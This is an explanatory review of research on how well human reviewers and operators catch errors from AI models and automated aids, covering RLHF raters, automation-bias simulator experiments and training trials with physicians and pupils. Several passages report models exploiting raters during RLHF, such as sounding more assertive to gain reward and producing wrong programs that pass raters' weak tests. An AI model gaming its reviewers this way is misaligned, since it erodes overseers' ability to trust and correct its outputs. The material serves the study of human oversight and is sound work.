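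Human review works much better for some tasks. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words often look odd on the page, and a clinician who was in the room can compare the note with their memory of the visit. Neither advantage helps much in checking a plausible reply to a patient's message. Even in these notes, omissions may be particularly hard to spot, according to the same paper.

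There is no single current miss rate. Screened students misjudge fewer than one answer in five when they can work out the problem themselves, while most physicians let errors through in drafted replies. The tasks differ too much to show whether raters have improved or declined since 2022. None of these studies tested people on the models of late 2026, which make fewer errors. We don't know whether people catch a larger or smaller share of the errors that remain, but the results on RLHF are a reason to expect a smaller share.

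### In-house and outside raters

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared trained in-house raters with members of the public on 209 pairs of responses. The in-house raters were highly educated and had gone through several rounds of training. Each group recorded whether the first response was better than, equal to or worse than the second. Their verdicts matched on 70% of pairs and were opposite on 4.5%. On the rest, one group preferred one response and the other rated the two equal.

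This comparison has no answer key, so it can't show that the in-house raters were better. Yan and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge 85 examples, chosen mainly because the two groups had disagreed. Its judgments matched the in-house raters' on 64% and the outside raters' on 44%. But GPT-4 can also be wrong, and its judgments may reflect some of the same preferences as those of highly educated raters.

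Even with an answer key, the comparison would not separate the effect of training from the effect of selection. Suppose half of all applicants catch 60% of errors and the other half catch 20%. A company that hires only the better half and sends them on a course that teaches them nothing will have in-house raters who catch 60%, against 40% for the public. The groups may also differ in pay, time and job security. The gap between the workers and the researchers in Hosking and colleagues' study has the same problem, since the researchers knew the subject and had good reason to be thorough.

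Raters can also agree because of how they were selected rather than because they are skilled. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI chose raters for an earlier model partly because they agreed with its researchers. Raters chosen this way may well miss the same errors the researchers miss. To isolate the effect of training, a company would have to take raters from one pool, randomly assign some of them to the course, and test everyone on the same planted errors.

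### Where the errors get through

Training in suspended judgment should help most when raters accept outputs without checking them. The workers in Hosking and colleagues' study are the most likely example. Their instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of responses, and median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker probably spent less than three minutes checking two responses for seven types of error, which left little time to look anything up. The workers were paying attention, since in over 97% of cases they gave lower ratings to responses that answered the wrong request. They seem to have read the text without checking the facts, although nobody recorded their searches.

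In the programming task, raters checked the programs but still missed errors. After RLHF, some wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests that a rater had written. These raters had already withheld judgment to look for evidence, so telling them to do so would have added little, and they needed better tests. Similarly, a rater who looked up a model's quotation in the long passage might find that it was genuine, even though the model had picked it to support the wrong answer. The maths students had only their own working to check against, so they probably made many of their mistakes despite checking.

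It is harder to tell how often raters notice an error and excuse it. A physician who decides a mistake is too minor to fix sends the same message as one who never noticed it. Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors lowered an output's overall quality score much less than a refusal to answer did, but the scores don't show whether raters missed the errors or forgave them. An experimenter could find out by asking raters after each approval whether anything had bothered them.

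The summary study falls somewhere between these cases. Contractors had the passage in front of them, but nobody recorded how much of it they read, so they may have missed flaws because they checked too little or because they checked poorly. Teaching reviewers a rule about what to read could help a lot if most of the contractors never reached the relevant paragraph, but not if they read it and didn't see the problem.

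### How shared mistakes reach the model

Random mistakes in ratings do limited damage. Suppose five raters compare the current and the outdated answer about the pension age, and each independently has a 70% chance of choosing the current one. The majority will be right 84% of the time, and adding raters raises that figure towards 100%. But if the outdated answer is better written, and each rater therefore has only a 30% chance of choosing correctly, the majority will be right 16% of the time, and adding raters lowers that figure towards zero.

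The raters in *HALLMARK* (2026) were three language models rather than people, and they judged whether academic citations were genuine. Their majority vote was right on 97.5% of 80 fabricated citations but on only 32.7% of 52 genuine papers that an earlier version of the answer key had wrongly labelled. A developer who had used the vote to check that key would have confirmed most of those errors.

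Raters can make the same mistakes for many reasons. Casper and colleagues list common misconceptions, time pressure, and payment per example, which rewards hasty work. Tiredness during long sessions is another cause. The task can also bias raters in one direction, as when people asked to pick the more harmless response favour evasive ones.

A reward model then turns these choices into scores. In the standard method, which Yan and colleagues set out, the chance that raters prefer answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the two scores:

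score of A − score of B = ln(share preferring A ÷ share preferring B)

If 70% of raters prefer the outdated answer, the reward model learns to score it ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85, above the current one. More ratings of the same kind only make that estimate more precise. RLHF then extends the preference to questions no rater saw. If raters like an assertive tone, for example, the model can raise its score by sounding confident. Hosking and colleagues found early signs of this. A model trained with RLHF sounded more assertive than another model with similar quality ratings, but the two also differed in other ways.

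The programming experiment shows how closely a model can adapt to raters' habits. Raters in a pilot wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, as a stand-in for human approval. The raters in the main study wrote their own tests, but many of the wrong programs passed those too.

Raters' miss rate can rise even if the model never becomes more persuasive. Suppose raters catch 60 of 100 wrong outputs. If training then removes 54 of the errors they catch and none of the 40 they miss, 46 errors remain, and raters still miss 40 of them. The miss rate has risen from 40% to 87%, though the model is much better and the raters haven't changed. A miss rate measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to the miss rate on the next.

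Majority voting makes it harder to reduce missed errors by training raters. If one rater in five looks up the pension age and rejects an outdated answer, but the other four approve it without checking, the only verified rating is discarded. Training only a few raters could therefore help them catch more errors without changing the model, unless the developer gave extra weight to ratings that came with evidence.

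## Training experiments with operators of automated aids

By the late 1990s, psychologists were training some operators of automated aids but not others, and giving both groups the same errors to catch. The aids, which were usually right, raised alarms or recommended actions in a simulated aircraft or spacecraft. The researchers decided in advance when an aid would fail, so they knew the correct response every time.

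### Explaining the errors in advance

In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka first measured how an imperfect aid affects untrained people. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred on a screen. They also watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had an aid that announced each event and told them what to press.

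The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong directives, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. Switching the aid off would still have made overall performance worse, because students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for students without it.

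These students didn't overrate the aid. It was right 94% of the time, and they guessed about 82%. They thought it was wrong nearly one time in five and still followed most of its wrong directives, so doubting an aid evidently doesn't make people look at the gauges. (Students who thought it failed more often did make fewer errors, but perhaps only because they had noticed more of its failures.)

Skitka then tested some remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. They made four simulated flights with an aid that again missed six events and gave six wrong directives. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped monitor the screen while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

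The crews received one of three briefings, followed by five minutes of practice. One briefing mentioned that they could check the aid against the gauges and map. Another told them that they must check every directive. The longest gave the same instruction, explained that people tend to over-rely on such aids, described omission and commission errors, and told the students how to prevent them. Half the crews also saw the word "Verify" with every directive.

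| Briefing | Wrong directives followed (of 6) |
|---|---|
| Students could check the aid | 3.84 |
| Students must check the aid | 3.31 |
| Students must check the aid, with an explanation of the two errors | 2.59 |

The longest briefing cut commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary one. Simply ordering operators to check didn't reliably reduce these errors, though it may have had a benefit too small for this experiment to detect.

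Skitka reports that the group with the longest briefing did significantly better than both of the others. It averaged 1.25 fewer errors than the group with the ordinary briefing, a gap of about three standard errors if each group had 32 crews. But it averaged only 0.72 fewer than the group given only the order, which is about one and a half standard errors. So the whole briefing very probably helped, but it is less certain that the explanation made the difference. From the explanation, students could also more or less tell what the experimenters would be counting. Even the best group followed 43% of the wrong directives, although the correct information was on the same screen.

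Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and no briefing changed that, even the longest, which told them to keep watching when the aid was silent. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the journal version of the experiment, also reports that the training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A likely reason is that a directive gives the operator something to check at a particular moment, whereas an unannounced event has no such cue, so a student has to keep scanning the gauges while also tracking the target. The developer whose coding agent silently left out a file also has no cue to check.

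Having a second person didn't reduce either kind of error. If two people each miss 31% of events independently, both will miss the same event less than 10% of the time. The pairs did much worse than that, so their errors evidently weren't independent. Skitka discusses earlier research on social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when a group shares a task. The multiplication problems probably also hurt the pairs' performance. A parallel NASA study found that automation bias also persisted in two-person crews of pilots, although the study had no solo pilots for comparison.

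The "Verify" prompt made no difference either. It appeared with both right and wrong directives, so students could not use it to tell which directives to check. This suggests that the simplest fixed rule, "check everything", may not help, at least when people only hear or read it and have other work to do.

### Letting the aid fail during practice

Dietrich Manzey and colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology tried a different kind of training, in which people discover for themselves that the aid can be wrong. Participants supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, an aid raised an alarm, named the cause and recommended a repair. Participants also had to record a reading every minute and click an icon that appeared at unpredictable times.

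The simulation records whether operators look at the evidence before accepting the aid's advice. Tank levels, flow rates and graphs stay hidden until the operator clicks on them, and each then appears for ten seconds. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that operators can verify most diagnoses by looking at two to four readings.

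Manzey, Bahner and Hüper (2006) had the aid give some participants false diagnoses during training, and only told the others that this might happen. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) summarises the results. The participants who had experienced false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't look at the readings any more often when the aid reported no fault.

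Bahner and colleagues then tested the opposite failure, in which the aid raises no alarm when a fault occurs. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who didn't follow the procedure. In a four-hour session, the students practised finding and fixing faults by hand. On another day, they learned to use the aid and were all told that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half of them, the aid missed two of the ten faults during practice. These students wrote down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done, so they learned what they had missed. The other students practised with an aid that never failed.

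The 100-minute test came later in the same session. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly, missed the thirteenth and gave a false diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| | Practised with missed alarms | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on readings per minute before a fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 18.2% | 80% |
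| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 18.2% | 22.2% |
| Relevant readings checked after an alarm | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the false diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The groups were very small, and the figures for the first missed fault correspond to about two people out of eleven and eight out of ten. A difference that large is still unlikely to be due to chance.

By the second missed fault, the students who had only received a warning had caught up with those who had practised with failures. So for this kind of error, practice did about as much as experiencing one real failure. It can still be valuable when the first real failure would do serious harm, because the trained students experienced their first failure in training, where it did none.

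But people learn from a real failure only if they find out about it. In the simulation, an unreported fault pushes oxygen or pressure further out of range, and a wrong repair leaves the system broken. An accountant who copies the wrong notice period into a letter may hear about it a year later or never. Reviewers of AI outputs can't rely on finding out about their mistakes through their work, so practice followed by feedback may help them more than it helped the Berlin students. Planting known errors in live work is another way to teach them.

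### Why the benefit was so narrow

Practising with missed alarms didn't help students reject a false diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues' explanation is that people seem to decide separately how far to trust each of the Berlin aid's two functions, detecting faults and diagnosing them. Students who had seen the aid miss a fault had reason to doubt it when it raised no alarm, but no new reason to doubt its diagnoses, which were always right during practice. Bahner and colleagues consider this sensible, because an aid can be good at one job and bad at another. It conflicts with earlier work by Muir and Moray, who found that distrust spread from one function of a system to another.

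The two failures also call for different habits, and a person can easily acquire one without the other. Catching a fault that the aid has missed requires the operator to look at readings when nothing seems to be happening, while catching a false diagnosis requires looking at particular readings after an alarm.

The commission errors alone don't prove that the benefit was specific, because the aid had missed two faults during the test before it gave the false diagnosis, so both groups had by then worked with an aid that failed. The first nine faults provide better evidence. Only one group had experienced failures at that stage, yet both checked about 60% of the relevant readings. With 23 people, that comparison could easily miss a modest benefit. But Manzey, Bahner and Hüper found the same pattern in reverse. Also, about 17 of the 23 people followed the false diagnosis after two missed alarms,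 which would be surprising if doubts about alarms carried over to diagnoses.

Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function of the aid. Reviewers of AI outputs would then practise on every kind of error they need to catch, since practice with invented citations might do little to help them notice a missing file. It is less clear what counts as a kind of error in AI outputs. A language model can quote, summarise, calculate and report on its own work in one paragraph, and reviewers who catch a bad calculation might become more careful about the whole paragraph or only about the numbers.

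### Looking without seeing

About one in five of the students who followed the false diagnosis, only three or four people, had looked at every reading they needed to reject it. They had done the checking that a course would teach, but still followed the diagnosis.

In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey investigated such cases in a larger experiment with 88 engineering students. The students first had to pass a test of finding and managing faults by hand. The researchers told all of them that the aid was reliable but imperfect and that they should always check its diagnoses. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis was false. It then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a critical false one. As soon as a student accepted or rejected that diagnosis, the program stopped and the researchers asked what the student had looked at and what the readings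 had been.

Eleven students accepted the critical false diagnosis. Six of them hadn't opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of those couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but accepted the diagnosis anyway, and couldn't clearly explain why. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had similar trouble remembering the readings.

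Six students didn't check fully, four checked without taking in the result, and one took it in but didn't act on it. Training people to withhold a decision until they have checked would mainly help the first six. The other five would look like careful reviewers in a log of clicks, which records whether people open the evidence but not whether they read it properly. To find out, an employer could ask the accountant to write down the notice period in the lease before approving the summary.

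The main comparison in the experiment was between students who had already experienced a false diagnosis and those who hadn't.

| | Followed the critical false diagnosis after 5 correct ones | Followed it after 20 correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier false diagnosis | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier false diagnosis | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, one earlier false diagnosis reduced commission errors from 9 students in 44 (about 20%) to 2 in 44 (4.5%). This fits the view that experiencing a kind of failure protects people from it. The false diagnosis came at the start of the working session rather than in a separate course, but a trainer could arrange the same thing.

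In the groups that worked longer, Reichenbach and colleagues also tracked trust and checking over two hours. Trust fell sharply after the early false diagnosis and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Checking didn't fall as trust returned. Students who experienced the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others. People can evidently trust an aid and still keep checking it, as reviewers of good models need to do.

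The apparent reduction in errors from this attitude came almost entirely from students who had worked for only half an hour. After two hours, the error counts in the two groups were 3 of 22 and 2 of 22, although one group was still checking more than the other. These numbers are too small to show whether the reduction lasted.

Results also varied considerably across the Berlin experiments. Manzey and colleagues note that 21% of participants made a commission error in one earlier experiment and 75% in another. Of Reichenbach's students who had never experienced a false diagnosis, only about 20% followed the critical false diagnosis, far fewer than in Bahner and colleagues' experiment. They also checked 92% of the relevant readings, compared with 60% in Bahner's. The researchers had changed both the simulation and the procedure between the two experiments, so the cause is uncertain. The test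 of manual skill is one plausible reason, since people who know how to find a fault themselves may find it easier to check someone else's diagnosis. If so, teaching reviewers how to check could matter more than teaching them that the aid is fallible.

Manzey and colleagues' second experiment tested the same question as Reichenbach's and led to the same conclusions, including the three causes of commission errors. The same three researchers wrote both papers, so the experiment adds little independent confirmation.

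### Can training prevent automation bias?

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Manzey probably still thought training had some effect, since he had already worked on experiments in which it helped.

The conclusion that training cannot prevent automation bias is right only in the sense that training did not eliminate it. Skitka's longest briefing cut commission errors by about a third, but students who received it still followed more than two of the six wrong directives. Practising with missed alarms cut errors on the first missed fault by about three-quarters. These results suggest that training can reduce automation bias, sometimes substantially, but the reduction may not extend to other kinds of failure.

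Training also helped more than instructions alone in these experiments. Skitka's order to check had no reliable effect, but explaining the errors helped more, at least in Skitka's sample. All the students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment heard a warning, and 80% of those who had only the warning overlooked the first fault that the aid missed. Direct experience of a failure helped more than the warning alone. No experiment here compared an explanation with direct experience, so it isn't clear which is better.

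*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* gives attention a central role in its explanation. Complacency, or insufficient monitoring of an automated system, occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Experts are prone to it too, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. Training may have helped only partly because it can change what operators intend to do without increasing how much they can watch at once. Every participant in these experiments had several tasks. Training might work better for a reviewer with one document open and plenty of time, and worse for one with a long queue.

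*Check the box!*, a study of automation bias in hiring with AI, cites Skitka's crew experiment as evidence that people do better if they learn about the bias and are told they should verify. This is accurate for commission errors, but the study doesn't mention that the training had no effect on omission errors. It also cites a flight simulation in which making people responsible for their accuracy or overall performance reduced automation bias, so training isn't the only way to get people to check.

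Alberdi (2009), drawing on work in computer-assisted cancer detection, argues that it is too simple to blame such errors on complacency and treat training as the natural defence. The behaviour of the Berlin students who opened every reading and still accepted a false diagnosis supports this argument, because they weren't complacent in the usual sense and telling them to check would not have helped.

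### From gauges to documents

Almost all the participants in the training experiments were students who had just learned the task. Experienced professionals might need less training, but wrong suggestions can still mislead them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of what they thought was a new AI product. When its suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. So professionals have room to improve, although this experiment didn't test whether training would help them.

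Some researchers have tried failure-based training with professionals or other experienced operators. In *Using problem-based exploratory training to improve pilot understanding of autopilot functions* (2024), van Leeuwen, Landman and colleagues had 45 general aviation pilots diagnose autopilot failures in a moving simulator. The pilots were in groups that differed in how much they knew about the failures beforehand and how much guidance they received. All of the pilots practised on failures, so the experiment compares versions of this training but can't show how much it helps compared with no such training.

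The tests also came soon after the training. Skitka's students flew straight after their briefing and five minutes of practice, and Bahner's students practiced with the aid and took their test in the same session. Reichenbach and colleagues followed the groups that worked longest for two hours. A company needs the reviewers it trains to keep checking for months, through thousands of outputs.

The evidence available to participants is probably the largest difference from reviewing AI outputs. Skitka's students had it on the screen and knew it was accurate, and the Berlin students could usually reach it with a few clicks. In the earlier example of a forty-page lease, where a check revealed one error in five, much more checking raised the catch rate only from 9% to 16%. If a check had always revealed the error, the same change would have raised it from 45% to 81%. The simulator results may therefore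 overstate how much the same training would help the accountant. (Experiments with physicians and students who use language models come closer to the accountant's situation.)

Suspicion also does unusually little harm when good evidence is easy to reach. An operator who doubts a correct directive can look at the gauge, see that the aid is right and carry on, but a reviewer who doubts a correct summary and can't find the relevant clause may send the summary back. The published reports of Skitka's crew experiment and of the experiments by Bahner, Reichenbach and their colleagues give how often people accepted bad advice, but not how often they rejected good advice. We therefore can't calculate d′ for any of these experiments, or say how much of the improvement would remain in work where a needless objection does harm.

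## Training experiments with people checking language-model answers

Unlike the simulator experiments, a small trial with ChatGPT measured how often people refused good advice as well as how often they followed bad advice. Its result suggests that a leaflet is unlikely to stop overreliance.

### A five-minute lesson

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned final-year school pupils in Estonia to read one of two texts. The shorter text introduced ChatGPT and its strengths. The longer one also explained how the model works, where it goes wrong and how to use it sensibly, with screenshots of real mistakes. Pupils spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the longer text. Everyone then saw eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT, and decided whether to use the answer. Four of the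 answers were wrong but looked trustworthy at first.

The results cover 36 pupils, 19 of whom had read the longer text.

| | Short introduction | Lesson on ChatGPT's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 44.1% | 51.3% |
| Right answers rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| d′ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| c | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Right decisions | 62.5% | 57.2% |

The last three rows are calculated from the group averages in the first two. Only the increase in rejected right answers was statistically significant, and with so few pupils the fall in d′ could easily be due to chance. But there is no sign that d′ improved, even though Puppart and Aru left out five pupils who had read the lesson in under 30 seconds. The lesson seems to have made pupils more willing to reject answers without making them better at choosing which to reject.

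Puppart and Aru doubt that a general aversion to ChatGPT explains this, because aversion should also have led pupils to reject more wrong answers. But pupils did reject more wrong answers, by 7 points. The trial was too small to distinguish a rise of 7 points from one of 18, so a general aversion fits the figures reasonably well.

The pupils' choices after rejecting a wrong answer support the same conclusion. They had to choose from four other options, one of which was right, and across both groups they chose it 22 times out of 69, which is not much better than guessing. Most of them therefore can't have checked ChatGPT's answer by working out the right one. Some may have spotted a flaw in its reasoning without solving the puzzle, which would still be useful for a rater to do.

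Both groups took about a minute and a half to decide, so the lesson didn't slow pupils down either. Pupils who took longer over the wrong answers accepted fewer of them, but those who took longer over the right answers also rejected more of them.

Puppart and Aru cite another study, in which a text by Morrill and Noetel (2023) that took five minutes to read reduced both kinds of mistake, although earlier experiments of this sort used simulated AI systems instead of a chatbot. But calls for scepticism tended to worsen people's decisions in two image-classification experiments where the AI's advice got worse over time, according to *Study published: Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary by the German research centre TRR 318 of work by Peters and Scharlau.

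Knowing more about AI may still help. Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues (2025), in *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?*, measured participants' AI literacy (their knowledge of how AI systems work and fail) but did not try to teach it. In a programming task, the more literate participants took less of the AI's advice, both good and bad, and the difference was larger for bad advice. People who know a lot about AI probably know more about programming too, so a course in AI literacy might not produce the same pattern.

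### Twenty hours of training for physicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual resources, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received recommendations in which the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six cases. Three graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

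Physicians who received the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases without planted errors and 76.1% of cases with them.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained a planted error. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the gap in the three with errors was about twice as large, or 28 points.

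Trained physicians did worse when the advice was wrong, losing 14 points on average. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the 20 hours of training helped. If untrained physicians would have lost 28 points, the training halved the loss, but if they would also have lost 14, it had no effect.

Some of the 14-point gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice, because the comparison group had correct advice on the same cases. Suppose physicians score 75% on a case by themselves and 85% with correct advice. A physician who spotted and ignored all three planted errors would score 85% on three cases and 75% on the other three, for an average of 80%, which is five points below the comparison group. The size of the gap makes it unlikely that this explains everything. A third group working without ChatGPT would have separated the two effects.

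Two related trials trained all their participants, so neither can show the effect of training. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* recruited 60 physicians. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* recruited 72 and planted errors in three of six ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations. Half of these 72 physicians also saw estimates of ChatGPT's accuracy, both in general and on each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, so the training had left room for improvement.

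### A two-hour workshop in a school

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) included an untrained group in their study, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*. Some pupils at a French middle school attended a two-hour workshop on how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. In small groups, they practised reading a task and a proposed prompt, predicting whether the prompt would get a good answer, trying it, judging the result, and then revising the prompt or asking again if needed.

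Two days later, these pupils and others who had not attended the workshop used a chatbot to solve six science problems that the workshop hadn't covered. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, and nobody told the pupils this.

| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
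| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score for final answers (of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The clearest difference was that trained pupils asked follow-up questions roughly twice as often. Their judgments of whether the chatbot had answered correctly also depended more on whether the prompt was complete, which Clerc and colleagues take as a sign of better judgment. But pupils judged answers only for prompts they had accepted, and the trained pupils had already rejected more of the incomplete ones.

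The workshop had less effect on pupils' ability to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Their average d′ was 0.53, against 0.28 for untrained pupils, a difference that could be due to chance. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mostly helped pupils to act when they noticed a problem. It may also have made needless objections less harmful. When untrained pupils replaced a complete prompt with their own, their answers scored about 4 points lower than when they accepted one, but trained pupils' scores did not drop when they did the same.

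Pupils applied the routine to problems they hadn't practised, which is encouraging for transfer. But asking a chatbot a follow-up question doesn't verify its answer, and Clerc and colleagues say the workshop didn't cover checking facts against outside sources. An incomplete prompt is also a fault in the question. A pupil can find it by comparing the prompt with the exercise sheet, but that comparison won't reveal a subtle error in an answer.

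The design has weaknesses too. The researchers assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, and pupils in a class share teachers and lessons. The analysis allowed for repeated answers from the same pupil but not for what classmates share, so it probably overstates how certain the results are.

A further 27 pupils, about a quarter of those who attended the workshop, missed the test. If less motivated pupils were more likely to miss it, the trained group would look better than it should. The untrained group also included only pupils who turned up for the test, which limits the problem, but the trained pupils had to turn up twice. The two groups had given similar answers to a questionnaire about AI beforehand, but this is weak evidence that they were comparable, because the questionnaire did not predict how pupils behaved.

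Neither that questionnaire nor one about pupils' awareness of their own thinking predicted what the pupils did with the chatbot. The correlations with their final scores were 0.01 and 0.04. An employer therefore can't tell whether a course has worked by asking reviewers whether they now feel more critical.

That limits the value of several other recent trials. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people trained by playing the part of a language model, and afterwards rated their own AI literacy higher than a comparison group rated theirs. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) tested short health lessons on 592 Australian adults, and the main outcome was whether people intended to ask ChatGPT certain health questions. People might give the answers these researchers hoped for and still accept a wrong output.

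The two-day delay is longer than those in the simulator studies, but results after two days are still weak evidence of how a reviewer will perform in the third month of the job.

### Teaching people where a model fails

Teaching reviewers where a particular model makes mistakes would let them focus their checks on the outputs most likely to be wrong. General warnings don't give reviewers this information, and they had the weakest and most mixed effects in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people deal with false answers from AI advisers. Blanchard and colleagues consider descriptions of where a system tends to fail more promising, mainly because such descriptions improved error detection on three kinds of task in a study by Cabrera and colleagues.

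Mozannar and colleagues (2023) built a complete method for producing these lessons. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) divides it into four stages. The first stage takes a set of questions that the model has already answered and sorts them by whether the answer was right or wrong. In the second, a program looks for groups of similar questions that the model often gets wrong and describes each group in words, such as "linear equations in one variable". The third turns each description into advice, such as not using the model for linear equations, and teaches it with practice questions. The fourth tests whether the lesson helped.

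Not every pattern is worth teaching. Stringham and colleagues judge a pattern by two quantities:

coverage = wrong outputs that fit the pattern ÷ all wrong outputs

error ratio = wrong outputs that fit the pattern ÷ correct outputs that fit the pattern

Suppose a model has summarised 1,000 leases and made a serious error in 50 of them. A hundred of the leases have later amendments, and the model got 20 of those wrong. The pattern "leases with amendments" has a coverage of 20 ÷ 50, or 40%, and an error ratio of 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25. An accountant who checks only the amended leases reviews 10% of the summaries, which contain 40% of the serious errors.

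A pattern needs to cover a reasonably high share of the errors, and a reasonably high share of the summaries it fits need to be wrong. "Long documents" might cover nearly every error and still be useless, because most of the correct summaries are of long documents too. A pattern that fits only three summaries, all of them wrong, is hardly worth remembering.

According to Stringham and colleagues, people who learned an image-recognition model's weaknesses through Mozannar and colleagues' lessons classified certain images more accurately with its help. But the lessons didn't improve accuracy when people answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model of the time.

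To find the reason, Stringham and colleagues first checked whether there were any failure patterns to teach, using subject labels that people had already attached to the questions. They counted a subject as a failure pattern if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that the model got at least one question in three wrong. Some subjects met this threshold, so a lack of patterns wasn't the problem.

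The descriptions were a more likely cause. Stringham and colleagues had a language model rate how well various programs recovered the known patterns, from 1 for no match to 5 for a perfect one. Mozannar and colleagues' program scored 3.25 at best. A score of 3 often meant that the description left out something important, so people may have been studying poor descriptions. Simply showing GPT-4o the wrong answers and asking what they had in common scored as high as 4.5, though much lower in some cases.

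The last test may also have been the wrong one, because accuracy with an AI's help depends on whether people can answer the question themselves once they stop trusting the AI. Someone who learns that the model is bad at statistics won't answer more accurately if they are bad at statistics too.

Stringham and colleagues instead asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 exam questions. They then taught the participants Mozannar and colleagues' original descriptions and asked about the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 participants got better at predicting where the AI would fail, and the average improvement was large.

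The results varied widely by subject. Accuracy in anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% for questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios. Participants apparently applied some descriptions to questions they didn't fit. The experiment also had no group that answered twice without a lesson in between, and many participants were doctoral students who work on language models, or their friends. Participants didn't have to answer the exam questions, so the experiment can't confirm that they would have gained nothing in accuracy, though it makes that a plausible explanation of the earlier failure.

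Predicting errors is closer to a rater's job than answering exam questions is. A rater who suspects an answer is wrong can often look it up, reject it or pass it to a specialist. But the prediction only helps the rater decide where to look, and the rater still has to check whether a given answer is wrong.

Such a lesson also helps only with the errors that its patterns cover. In a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had an error ratio of at least 0.5 in five subjects, which together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had one such subject, which accounted for 11.2%. A reviewer who learned that pattern and checked nothing else would miss the other 89% of GPT-4o's errors. If this comparison is typical, better models have fewer strong error patterns to teach, and a trainer would have to include patterns with much lower error ratios. Stringham and colleagues think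 a lower threshold may make sense for highly accurate models and where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

### How long a lesson lasts

Each of these patterns is specific to one model. On the same maths problems, with the same threshold, three Claude models had four, seven and seven failure patterns. A new model can be weaker in some respects than the one it replaces, as GPT-6.2 was, so a lesson may be out of date within months.

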